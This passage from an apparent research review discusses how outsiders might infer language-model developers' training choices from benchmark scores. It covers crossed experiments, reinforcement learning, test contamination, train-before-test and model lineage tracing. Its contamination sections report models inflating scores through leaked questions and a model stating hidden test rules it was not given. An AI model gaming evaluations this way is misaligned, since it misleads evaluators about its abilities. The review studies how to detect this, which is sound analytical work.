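| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretraining | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

K-means groups the points without using any information about how the models were trained. Grouping by pretraining did as well as K-means and significantly better than shuffled labels, while grouping by instruction data did not. In a more detailed version with about 6,000 scores per model, both groupings did better than chance, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data.

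Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data in this experiment, but a silhouette of 0.104 indicates only weak clustering by base. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. Another reported index implies that the base accounts for about a fifth of the variation among the models and the instruction data for about an eighth, compared with just under a tenth for a random grouping. Together, the two leave most of the variation unexplained. The conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining is therefore stronger than these numbers support.

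The fine-tuning was also lighter than the original. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions kept at least 85% of the original MMLU gain, but some biases were much weaker. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.90 on in-group bias and 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the three reduced versions averaged 0.19 on both. If full post-training creates strong biases that the lighter version doesn't, the experiment understates the influence of post-training.

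A repeat with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B partly answers this objection. It used six models that outside teams had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette scores were 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.014 when grouped by instruction data and −0.001 when grouped at random, almost the same pattern as before. But with only three models in each group, even a perfect split has a p-value of 0.1. The outside teams also used different training procedures.

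In these comparisons, "pretraining" means everything about the base model, because OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. The comparisons also measure biases rather than capabilities, so the base model and the post-training data could contribute to a coding score in quite different proportions.

### Crossed designs that measure capabilities

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest crossed experiment on benchmark scores in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models. Their main analysis crosses ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with ten datasets and scores the results on twelve benchmarks. They also compared 757 of the models by the probabilities they assign to text from the benchmarks. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset, which agrees with Itzhak and colleagues.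 Models trained with LoRA were very close to fully trained ones in this comparison, although full training did better in maths. The use of LoRA may therefore matter less than the cut to Flan.

The experiment also bears on within-family covariance, which can differ between public fine-tunes of two bases just because people chose different data for each. When every base gets the same ten datasets, any remaining difference must come from how the bases respond. Harada and colleagues found that the correlations between benchmarks, calculated from the gains across datasets, were similar from base to base. The relationships between datasets varied much more, so two datasets could have similar effects on one base and conflicting effects on another. The similar benchmark correlations suggest that much of the difference in covariance between public base-model families reflects what people trained them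 on. The evidence is thin, however, since each correlation is calculated from about ten datasets of only 1,000 examples each.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues ran a cleaner and far more expensive experiment in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025). They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. Reasoning data, meaning worked answers to maths, coding and science problems, made up a fifth of the mix for three of the models and was left out for the fourth. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on different reasoning datasets. All four models had the same architecture and size, so the base effect here is an effect of pretraining data. The rows for pretraining with reasoning data are averages over those three models.

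| Pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Maths | Science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data | Small, high quality | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 |
| With reasoning data | Small, high quality | 58.7 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| With reasoning data | Large, diverse | 32.3 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 54.6 |

Adding reasoning data to pretraining, with the same fine-tuning, raised all four scores by 12 to 19 points. In a score matrix, this gain would look like general capability, and an analyst who removed the general factor would remove most of it. Switching from the large fine-tuning dataset to the small one, with the same pretraining, raised maths by 26 points and lowered instruction following by 11, a pattern that would remain visible in the residual profile.

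This is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer post-training choices from residuals, but it won't hold for every pretraining choice, because pretraining can also raise some scores much more than others. Before any fine-tuning, the model pretrained with the large, diverse reasoning data led the one pretrained without reasoning data by 28 points in maths but by less than one point in common-sense reasoning and reading.

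Akter and colleagues also conclude that the advantage from pretraining widens at every later stage, but their tables don't quite support that for reinforcement learning. Averaged over maths, science and code, the best model led the one pretrained without reasoning data by about 22 points after fine-tuning on the small dataset and 19 after reinforcement learning. The lead didn't grow, but it persisted, which is the more important result here.

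### Values and formatting

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference tuning, provide another test. They matter because they are themselves part of post-training, and developers usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models. When scoring one-word answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

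To rule out different training data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run with 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. With that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. The starting models were instruction-tuned, so the gap could have come from Meta's and Google's post-training, but the researchers found the same difference in the pretrained versions.

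The choice of base model also affects how well reward models work. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports gains of 3% to 14% from replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size.

Formatting differences between model families, by contrast, seem to arise mostly in post-training. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a classifier that used headings, bullet points and similar markup to identify which of four families a model belonged to. It was right 77.7% of the time for instruction-tuned models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for guessing. Whether pretraining or post-training dominates depends on what the researcher measures, and a result about values or formatting is weak evidence about coding scores.

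### Reinforcement learning on different bases

None of the crossed fine-tuning experiments above focuses on reinforcement learning, although current developers rely on it heavily. Studies that apply one reinforcement learning procedure to several base models often find that its effect depends heavily on the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that introduces problems in a planned order. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

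| Starting model | AIME 2025, ordinary | AIME 2025, curriculum | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +24.4 | +21.1 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | +18.9 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −10.0 | 0.0 | −18.2 | +14.4 |

The same ordinary procedure helped Qwen3-8B a great deal but hurt the Llama model. Which of the two procedures works better also depends on the base model. An observer who saw only the finished models could easily conclude that Qwen's developer had trained harder on maths. A 10-point difference on AIME 2025 is only three of its 30 problems, but the Llama model's 18-point loss on MATH-500 is about 90 problems.

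A model family that responds badly to reinforcement learning in one study may respond well in another. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports that an OLMo model learned its training problems but got no better at new ones, while Llama and Qwen models did improve. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), however, reinforcement learning raised an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model's MATH score from 30.2% to 37.4%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved factual recall in all three families.

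Some of this disagreement may come from the training that precedes reinforcement learning. In *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), models learned to search a database of linked facts, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage added 2.1, 6.5 and 1.3 points on three tests for a Qwen model, and 0.8, 2.4 and 1.2 for a Llama model that had scored higher after the first stage. *EvoLM* (2025) found the same effect within a single base model, where the gains from reinforcement learning shrank after many passes through the example data. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) used rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of correct answers. With these rewards, Llama-3.1-8B broke down by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a fine-tuned relative of that Qwen model stayed stable.

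Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, offer a reason why the base model should matter so much. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. As the base model wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems, they replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. In this small model, reinforcement learning seems mostly to have guided the use of abilities already learned in pretraining. If that is typical, a model family's gain from reinforcement learning reflects its base model as well as its developer's effort.

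### Stage-by-stage results from OLMo 3

Much longer reinforcement learning can still change a profile considerably. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole model family, so readers can follow one base model through every stage of training. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Benchmark | After example-based tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
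|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Between the last two columns, the developers only continued the same reinforcement learning run. Instruction following rose by 20 points and competition maths by about 6, while programming and general knowledge hardly changed. Pretraining can't explain any of these changes, because the base is the same. The same run might not do as much for another developer's base, however. The smaller OLMo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, offers a limited check. From the first column to the 750-step stage, the larger model gained 10.6 points on IFBench and 6.3 on AIME 2025. Over the corresponding stages, the smaller one gained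 11.6 and 7.0. These gains differ by at most one point, but the same developer trained both bases on nearly the same data.

The crossed experiments used far less compute for fine-tuning than the extended run. Itzhak and colleagues needed about 20 processor-days for each OLMo run, while the extended run took 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days, roughly a tenth of what it took to train the base model. OLMo 3's model is almost five times as large, but that explains only a small part of the difference. An experiment with so little post-training can't set an upper limit on what post-training does at a leading developer.

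The OLMo 3 release raises a further problem about the base model itself. After the main pretraining run, its developers added a midtraining phase on 100 billion tokens of selected text, including maths and code problems, instructions and worked reasoning. This was less than 2% of the smaller model's training text, but it raised that model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. A multiple-choice science average rose by only 3 points. A crossed design that starts from the finished base counts all of this as a base effect, even though midtraining is a recent, deliberate choice of emphasis, the kind of decision an observer hopes to infer. A strong base effect therefore doesn't mean that a developer's priorities had no part in the result.

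Model families may differ less earlier in pretraining. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tracked when models from four open families acquired simple skills such as copying, forming plurals and basic logic. The models acquired these skills in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.81), even though one was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary prose. However, these tasks are much easier than current benchmarks.

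### Why outsiders cannot cross closed models

A crossed design supports causal claims about the bases, the datasets and the amount of training in the experiment. If the same data produces a coding advantage on every base, a researcher can attribute the advantage to the data, but if it appears on only one base, the researcher has to attribute it to the combination of data and base. Extending either claim to a new base or to much longer training is a guess. For example, the gap between bases in the reward-model results shrank as the amount of preference data grew. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the same instruction data raised maths scores for Qwen but not for Llama or Gemma, so a claim based on Qwen alone would have been wrong for the other two.

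Such an experiment requires the base models' weights and the datasets, and developers of closed models release neither. Some sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer's training is normally applied on top of the developer's own post-training, so the effects of that post-training remain in every cell of the table. Train-before-test, which gives all models the same extra fine-tuning before scoring them, has the same limitation. An observer also can't assume that successive releases share a base model and differ only in post-training, because the base may have changed too, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

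For two closed developers, the observer has only the scores of 40 and 70 from the example, and has to estimate a base effect, a data effect and an interaction from the single difference between them. More benchmarks don't help, because each one adds three unknowns of its own. A developer's statement that two of its releases share a base would help, because the difference between them would then come from post-training, as it does for the two OLMo 3 models that differ only in the length of their reinforcement learning.

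## Detecting preparation for particular tests

A model may score unusually well on coding tests because its developer concentrated on coding, or because the developer prepared it for those particular tests. Both are undisclosed training choices, but in the second case the scores are much weaker evidence of what the model can do. An observer therefore has to rule out narrower preparation before inferring a broad emphasis on coding from high scores.

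### What each kind of training should do to the scores

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers enter the training data, by accident or on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchleaking" and uses "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without using its test questions.

Benchmaxxing overlaps with "training on the test task", a term from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on how each mixture affected benchmark scores.

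Broad training improves a skill without targeting any particular test. The table shows what should happen to a model's advantage over its rivals when the test changes.

| Source of the advantage | Same questions, reworded | New questions, same format | Same skill, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test questions | Shrinks | Disappears | Disappears |
| Training on the test task | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
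| Broad training | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Contamination of one benchmark raises scores in a single column of a score matrix, whereas training on the test task can raise scores in every column that shares a format, so its effect is easier to mistake for a skill. Suppose half the models in a table have practised multiple-choice questions and gain 10 points on every multiple-choice test. Whether a model has practised is a yes-or-no variable split evenly, so its variance is 0.25. The practice therefore adds 10 × 10 × 0.25 = 25 to the covariance of each pair of multiple-choice tests, but nothing to their covariance with other tests. PCA could then produce a component that looks like academic knowledge but reflects only practice with the format.

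### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like these at about that time. Newer models might also score higher because they used more computing power, so the researchers controlled for it by fitting

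A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones. The newer models' advantage shrank by more than nine-tenths, to about half a point on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant.

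Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this explanation by trying to create the same advantage. They fine-tuned some copies of the older models on the task data, and these beat the untouched copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning cut each gap to 0.6 points.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use "cloze" scoring, in which the model isn't shown a list of options and its answer is the completion to which it assigns the highest probability. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorising the questions should help in both formats,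 so most of the advantage on MMLU seems to come from skill at multiple choice.

Raw scores would have misled an observer comparing model families. Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After identical fine-tuning, all three families followed about the same trend. Fine-tuning also shrank the lead that models trained on both Chinese and English text had over mainly English ones, from 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K to about one point. An observer who saw only the raw scores could have wrongly credited the bilingual data for that lead.

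The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The researchers reused the same fine-tuned models for these, without adding data suited to the new tests.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before (points) | Remaining gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Better-matched fine-tuning data might close the remaining gaps too, but newer models could also have a real advantage on these tests. The causal argument depends on training on the test task eventually ceasing to help, and on the fine-tuning having taken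 every model to that point. The MMLU and GSM8K results are consistent with this, but the MATH result might not be.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the adjustment to a whole score matrix. They fine-tuned each of 61 models from six families separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used LoRA for up to five passes through the data, tried three learning rates, and chose the best version using separate validation questions.

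They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average about the order of 76% of model pairs before the fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

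The first principal component also grew, both across all the models and within each family that Zhang and colleagues analysed separately.

| Models | Number | τ before | τ after | First component before | First component after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen | 26 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Llama | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
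| Pythia | 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Yi | 7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |

A simple model shows why this matters for residual profiles. Suppose the score of model m on benchmark b is

λ_b × g_m + p_mb

where g is general capability, λ is the benchmark's loading on it, and p is the model's preparation for that benchmark. If developers prepare their models differently, p varies from model to model and produces further components. If identical fine-tuning brings every model to the same p on each benchmark, those components vanish and only the general factor remains.

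In the full table, the share of variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%. On this reading, unequal preparation accounted for roughly half of the variation that an analyst would otherwise attribute to specialised ability. Preparation for agentic tests could likewise explain some of the component that sets Claude models apart, although Zhang and colleagues tested neither Claude models nor agentic tasks.

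### Does equal fine-tuning remove only unequal preparation?

Identical fine-tuning can also remove real differences in ability. Suppose one developer gives its model long, varied training in maths and another gives its model none, and the models score 70% and 50%. Fine-tuning both on the same maths problems might bring them to 74% and 73%. The first model's advantage would almost disappear, even though it was better at maths on release. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures a model's potential after adaptation, and they recommend ordinary evaluation for judging a model as released.

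Scores measured after fine-tuning may leave out the evidence needed to infer training choices. The gain from fine-tuning could be more useful, since a small gain suggests that a model had already received similar training. But gains are also small for models near a benchmark's ceiling and for models too weak to learn the task.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the fine-tuning didn't simply impose a new ranking. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. The check left out the Gemma models because the software measured them unreliably. The result supports the claim that base models differ in a general ability that exists before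 fine-tuning, but it can't show that the differences erased by fine-tuning were superficial.

Model size accounts for much of the high agreement. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so almost any sensible test will rank many of the pairs correctly. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the tests' rankings agreed much less.

| Parameters (billions) | τ before | τ after |
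|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks agree on only 64% of model pairs. The Yi models in the earlier table, which all used similar amounts of pretraining compute, show similarly weak agreement. Even after fine-tuning, their first component explains just 67% of the variance. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise, since similar models have similar scores, but some could reflect lasting differences in ability. Observers usually want to compare leading developers' models, which are also close in general capability. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much specialisation would remain among these models after equal preparation.

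Part of the rise in the first component may also come from small models starting to score above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models normally needed about 10²² operations of pretraining compute to do so on MMLU. After training on 64,000 task examples, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰. A test can't rank models properly when many of them are guessing. Once they have learned the format, its ranking should agree better with those from other tests. This is still an effect of preparation, but it wouldn't apply to current leading models, which learned such formats long ago.

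The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. Most are multiple-choice, only two require the model to write an answer, and none tests programming or tool use. Zhang and colleagues dropped five candidates because more than 20% of the models failed to improve on them with fine-tuning, and a sixth benchmark because its ranking of the models ran opposite to the rankings from nearly all the others. Those exclusions are defensible, but they probably made the remaining benchmarks agree somewhat more.

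Outsiders can rarely apply the method to closed models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set. Putting five solved examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute that requires no access to the weights. This raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

### Comparing a benchmark with a new version of it

Other methods need only a model's answers. The simplest is to rewrite a benchmark's questions, or write new ones of the same kind, and see whether the score falls. But the new version may be harder, in which case even a model that never saw the original will do worse. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by comparing each model with others. They define contamination by its effect, as performance on a benchmark that doesn't generalise, whatever its cause. The test has four steps:

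1. Score a set of reference models on both the original benchmark and the new version.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the original score from the new one.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the models and questions to find out whether the excess could be due to chance.

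In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new version. Reference models with that score would be expected to get 37% on the original, but this model gets 72%, which is 35 points more than expected.

The new version can be a rewording of the questions, a newly generated set, or an existing benchmark for the same skill. To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on test questions or on rewordings of them, and kept the 61 whose training ended normally. The comparison with new questions detected 98% of these models, and the comparison with rewordings detected 89% of the 46 trained on the original wording. The estimated size of the effect also closely matched the true size (R² of 0.94).

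A check that only rewords the test questions is easy to defeat, because a model trained on rephrased questions will also do well on other rewordings. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching strings of words in the training data also miss rephrased questions.

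Models can also be sensitive to wording for reasons unrelated to test preparation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed results in both directions, which memorisation alone can't explain. Comparison with reference models corrects for the average effect of rewording, but not for one model's unusual sensitivity to it.

The comparison is most ambiguous when it uses two different benchmarks. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA result predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the gap arose because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA setup required it to choose an option immediately, and Microsoft had trained the Phi models heavily on reasoning. If they are right, the statistical test flagged contamination when the cause was a legitimate training emphasis, of the kind an observer might want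 to infer.

The method also depends on clean reference models. If most of them were trained on the original questions, inflated scores look normal against the curve. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and found that several, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, had excesses of 3 to 8 points on newly generated questions. They removed Mistral 7B but kept Llama 3 70B, which made the test more cautious, to avoid false alarms.

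### Leaked questions in recent models

Later work has not removed these difficulties. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It warns that tests based only on performance must separate exposure from task difficulty, prompt sensitivity and differences between model families.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows how hard that separation can be. The paper tested two models on 89 software tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting, but extra difficulty could explain most of both, because they differ by only 2.5 percentage points and there are no reference models to show how much harder the changed tasks are.

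What a model writes can be better evidence of preparation for a test than its scores. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules from the hidden tests that it had not been given, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, and a capable model could guess some of the rules. In one case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the vocal ranges for a four-part choir, which are also in music textbooks. But the increase from one release to the next is hard to explain by guessing alone.

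For base models, the evidence of exposure is much stronger. The experimenters gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other test questions and their answers, including a spelling mistake in one. Over many prompts, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 1% of GSM8K.

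To estimate the effect on scores, the experimenters marked every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four base models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. Exact reproduction proves exposure, but this correction is too harsh to measure ability or show how much of the score depends on that exposure, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the questions could still earn credit, and it answered about 86% of those correctly. Either most of its maths ability is real, or it had seen the remaining questions too and the strict matching rule missed them.

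If every model fine-tuned from a contaminated base inherits the same advantage, the leak will show only in the family's average profile.

### Published and withheld tasks

An observer can also compare tasks that developers could have trained on with tasks they couldn't. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison uses a difference-in-differences, which tracks how the gap between them changes from an older model to a newer one. If W is the average score on tasks with withheld solutions and P the average on tasks with published solutions, the change is

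(W_new − P_new) − (W_old − P_old)

If newer models have learned from the published solutions, P should rise more than W and the result should be negative. The calculation assumes that without contamination, better models would gain equally on both sets.

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a benchmark in which models build and modify Roblox games. The main suite has 84 tasks, and 13 models attempted each task 16 times. Solutions remain withheld for the 46 tasks released in October 2025 but are published for the 38 from April 2026. The researchers formed nine pairs of older and newer models and averaged the changes within each family.

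| Family | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.9 |
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |

The mean is −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. This is consistent with both no contamination and a substantial effect. With this much variation among four families, the mean would have to be about 6 points from zero to be significant, which is roughly as much as Claude, GPT and GLM each gained on the whole suite from one generation to the next.

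Gemini's −5.8 is weak evidence that Google's newer models trained on the published solutions. It is the most extreme of four noisy estimates, and Turkel and colleagues give no separate interval for it. They also found that newer models improved on different kinds of work in different families. If the two sets of tasks contain different proportions of script writing and scene editing, uneven improvement in those skills could produce the same number.

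A positive result would also be ambiguous. The October tasks' prompts and automatic checks had been public six months longer than those of the April tasks, so newer models could have benefited from that exposure instead. The April solutions had been public for less than four months when the last runs ended in July. Few of the models could have had much opportunity to train on them, so the comparison was unlikely to show an effect.

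Data from eight families with the same variation would narrow the interval to about 3 points on either side of the mean. But adding families would not reveal contamination that older and newer models share equally, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

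## Tracing which models descend from which

Even when a model's coding advantage holds up on new questions and formats, its developer may have gained it by starting from another company's model or training on that model's outputs, rather than by emphasising coding itself. Suppose companies A and B both sell models that are strong in coding and weak in maths. If B built its model from A's published weights, the matching profiles may reflect A's decisions alone. An analyst who doesn't know this will treat the models as independent and think both developers made the same choice. Analysts therefore have to establish which models descend from which before comparing model families.

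### Descent through weights and through outputs

In fine-tuning, the child starts with the parent's weights, and further training changes them, often only slightly. In distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated and can start from unrelated weights. Some models have both kinds of ancestor. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model.

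Comparing weights can help show whether a model was fine-tuned from another or distilled from it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights leave a fingerprint that survives training. Models trained on the same data in the same order did not converge on the same fingerprint. A matching fingerprint is therefore evidence of shared weights, and a distilled student with its own starting weights shouldn't acquire its teacher's fingerprint. But the weights of closed models are secret, so outsiders see only their outputs, and fine-tuned and distilled models can look much the same in their outputs.

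### Comparing the text that models produce

An early method for outputs came from population genetics. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treated the opening of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They sampled 32 continuations of each of 128 openings and kept only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens differently. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of opening g that begin with a, the similarity of two models is

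Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all openings and continuations. Suppose there is one opening, which the first model continues with "choc" 75% of the time and "vani" 25% of the time, while the second model does the reverse. The similarity is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. The distance is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.51, and a standard algorithm turns a table of distances into a tree.

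The method recovered the correct tree for five Mistral descendants with known ancestry, but it put the root in the wrong place when it used openings taken from computer code. Yax and colleagues therefore drew their larger trees, which cover 111 open and 45 closed models, without roots. These trees show which models are close but not which came first.

Models can also end up near each other without one descending from another. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models did, and their developers had trained all three on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Closed models are harder to compare because chat services add hidden text around the user's prompt, so the models are not continuing the same opening. Only 14 of the 45 closed models avoided this problem.

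Yax and colleagues also found that their distances between models predict benchmark scores. When they left out a whole family and predicted its members' scores from the other families, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. The average within single families was 0.64. Models that produce similar text tend to get similar scores, so an undisclosed relationship can produce a misleading match between score profiles.

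Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, avoided sampling altogether. They gave 1,018 models the same 10,000 passages and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to each passage. From this table they subtracted every model's average and then every passage's average. If qᵢ is the resulting list for model i and N is the number of passages, then

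|qᵢ − qⱼ|² / N ≈ 2 × KL(i, j)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The method needs each model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, which many closed services don't provide.

A model's nearest neighbours on this map are often, but not always, its relatives. Nine of the ten models closest to Llama-3-8B have Llama 3 in their names, and the closest is practically identical to it. But the ten closest to Google's CodeGemma-2B are all programming models from other developers, and none has Gemma in its name. The closest model to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base is another DeepSeek base with a different architecture, at a distance of 0.194 bits per byte, compared with 0.364 for the first model's own chat version. Similar training text could explain both the CodeGemma and DeepSeek results.

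General capability seems a less likely source of confusion, since *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that similar capability does not explain the groups its fingerprint finds. The fingerprints of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version have a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama model. Separating generations within the Qwen family is harder. In that test, a random pair from the same lineage group scores higher on similarity than a random pair from different groups about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

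### Why single wrong answers carry more information than totals

An invented example shows how much evidence a score matrix leaves out. Models T and U may each descend from model P. The analyst has the models' total scores on four tests and has also picked out ten questions on which P gives an unusual wrong answer.

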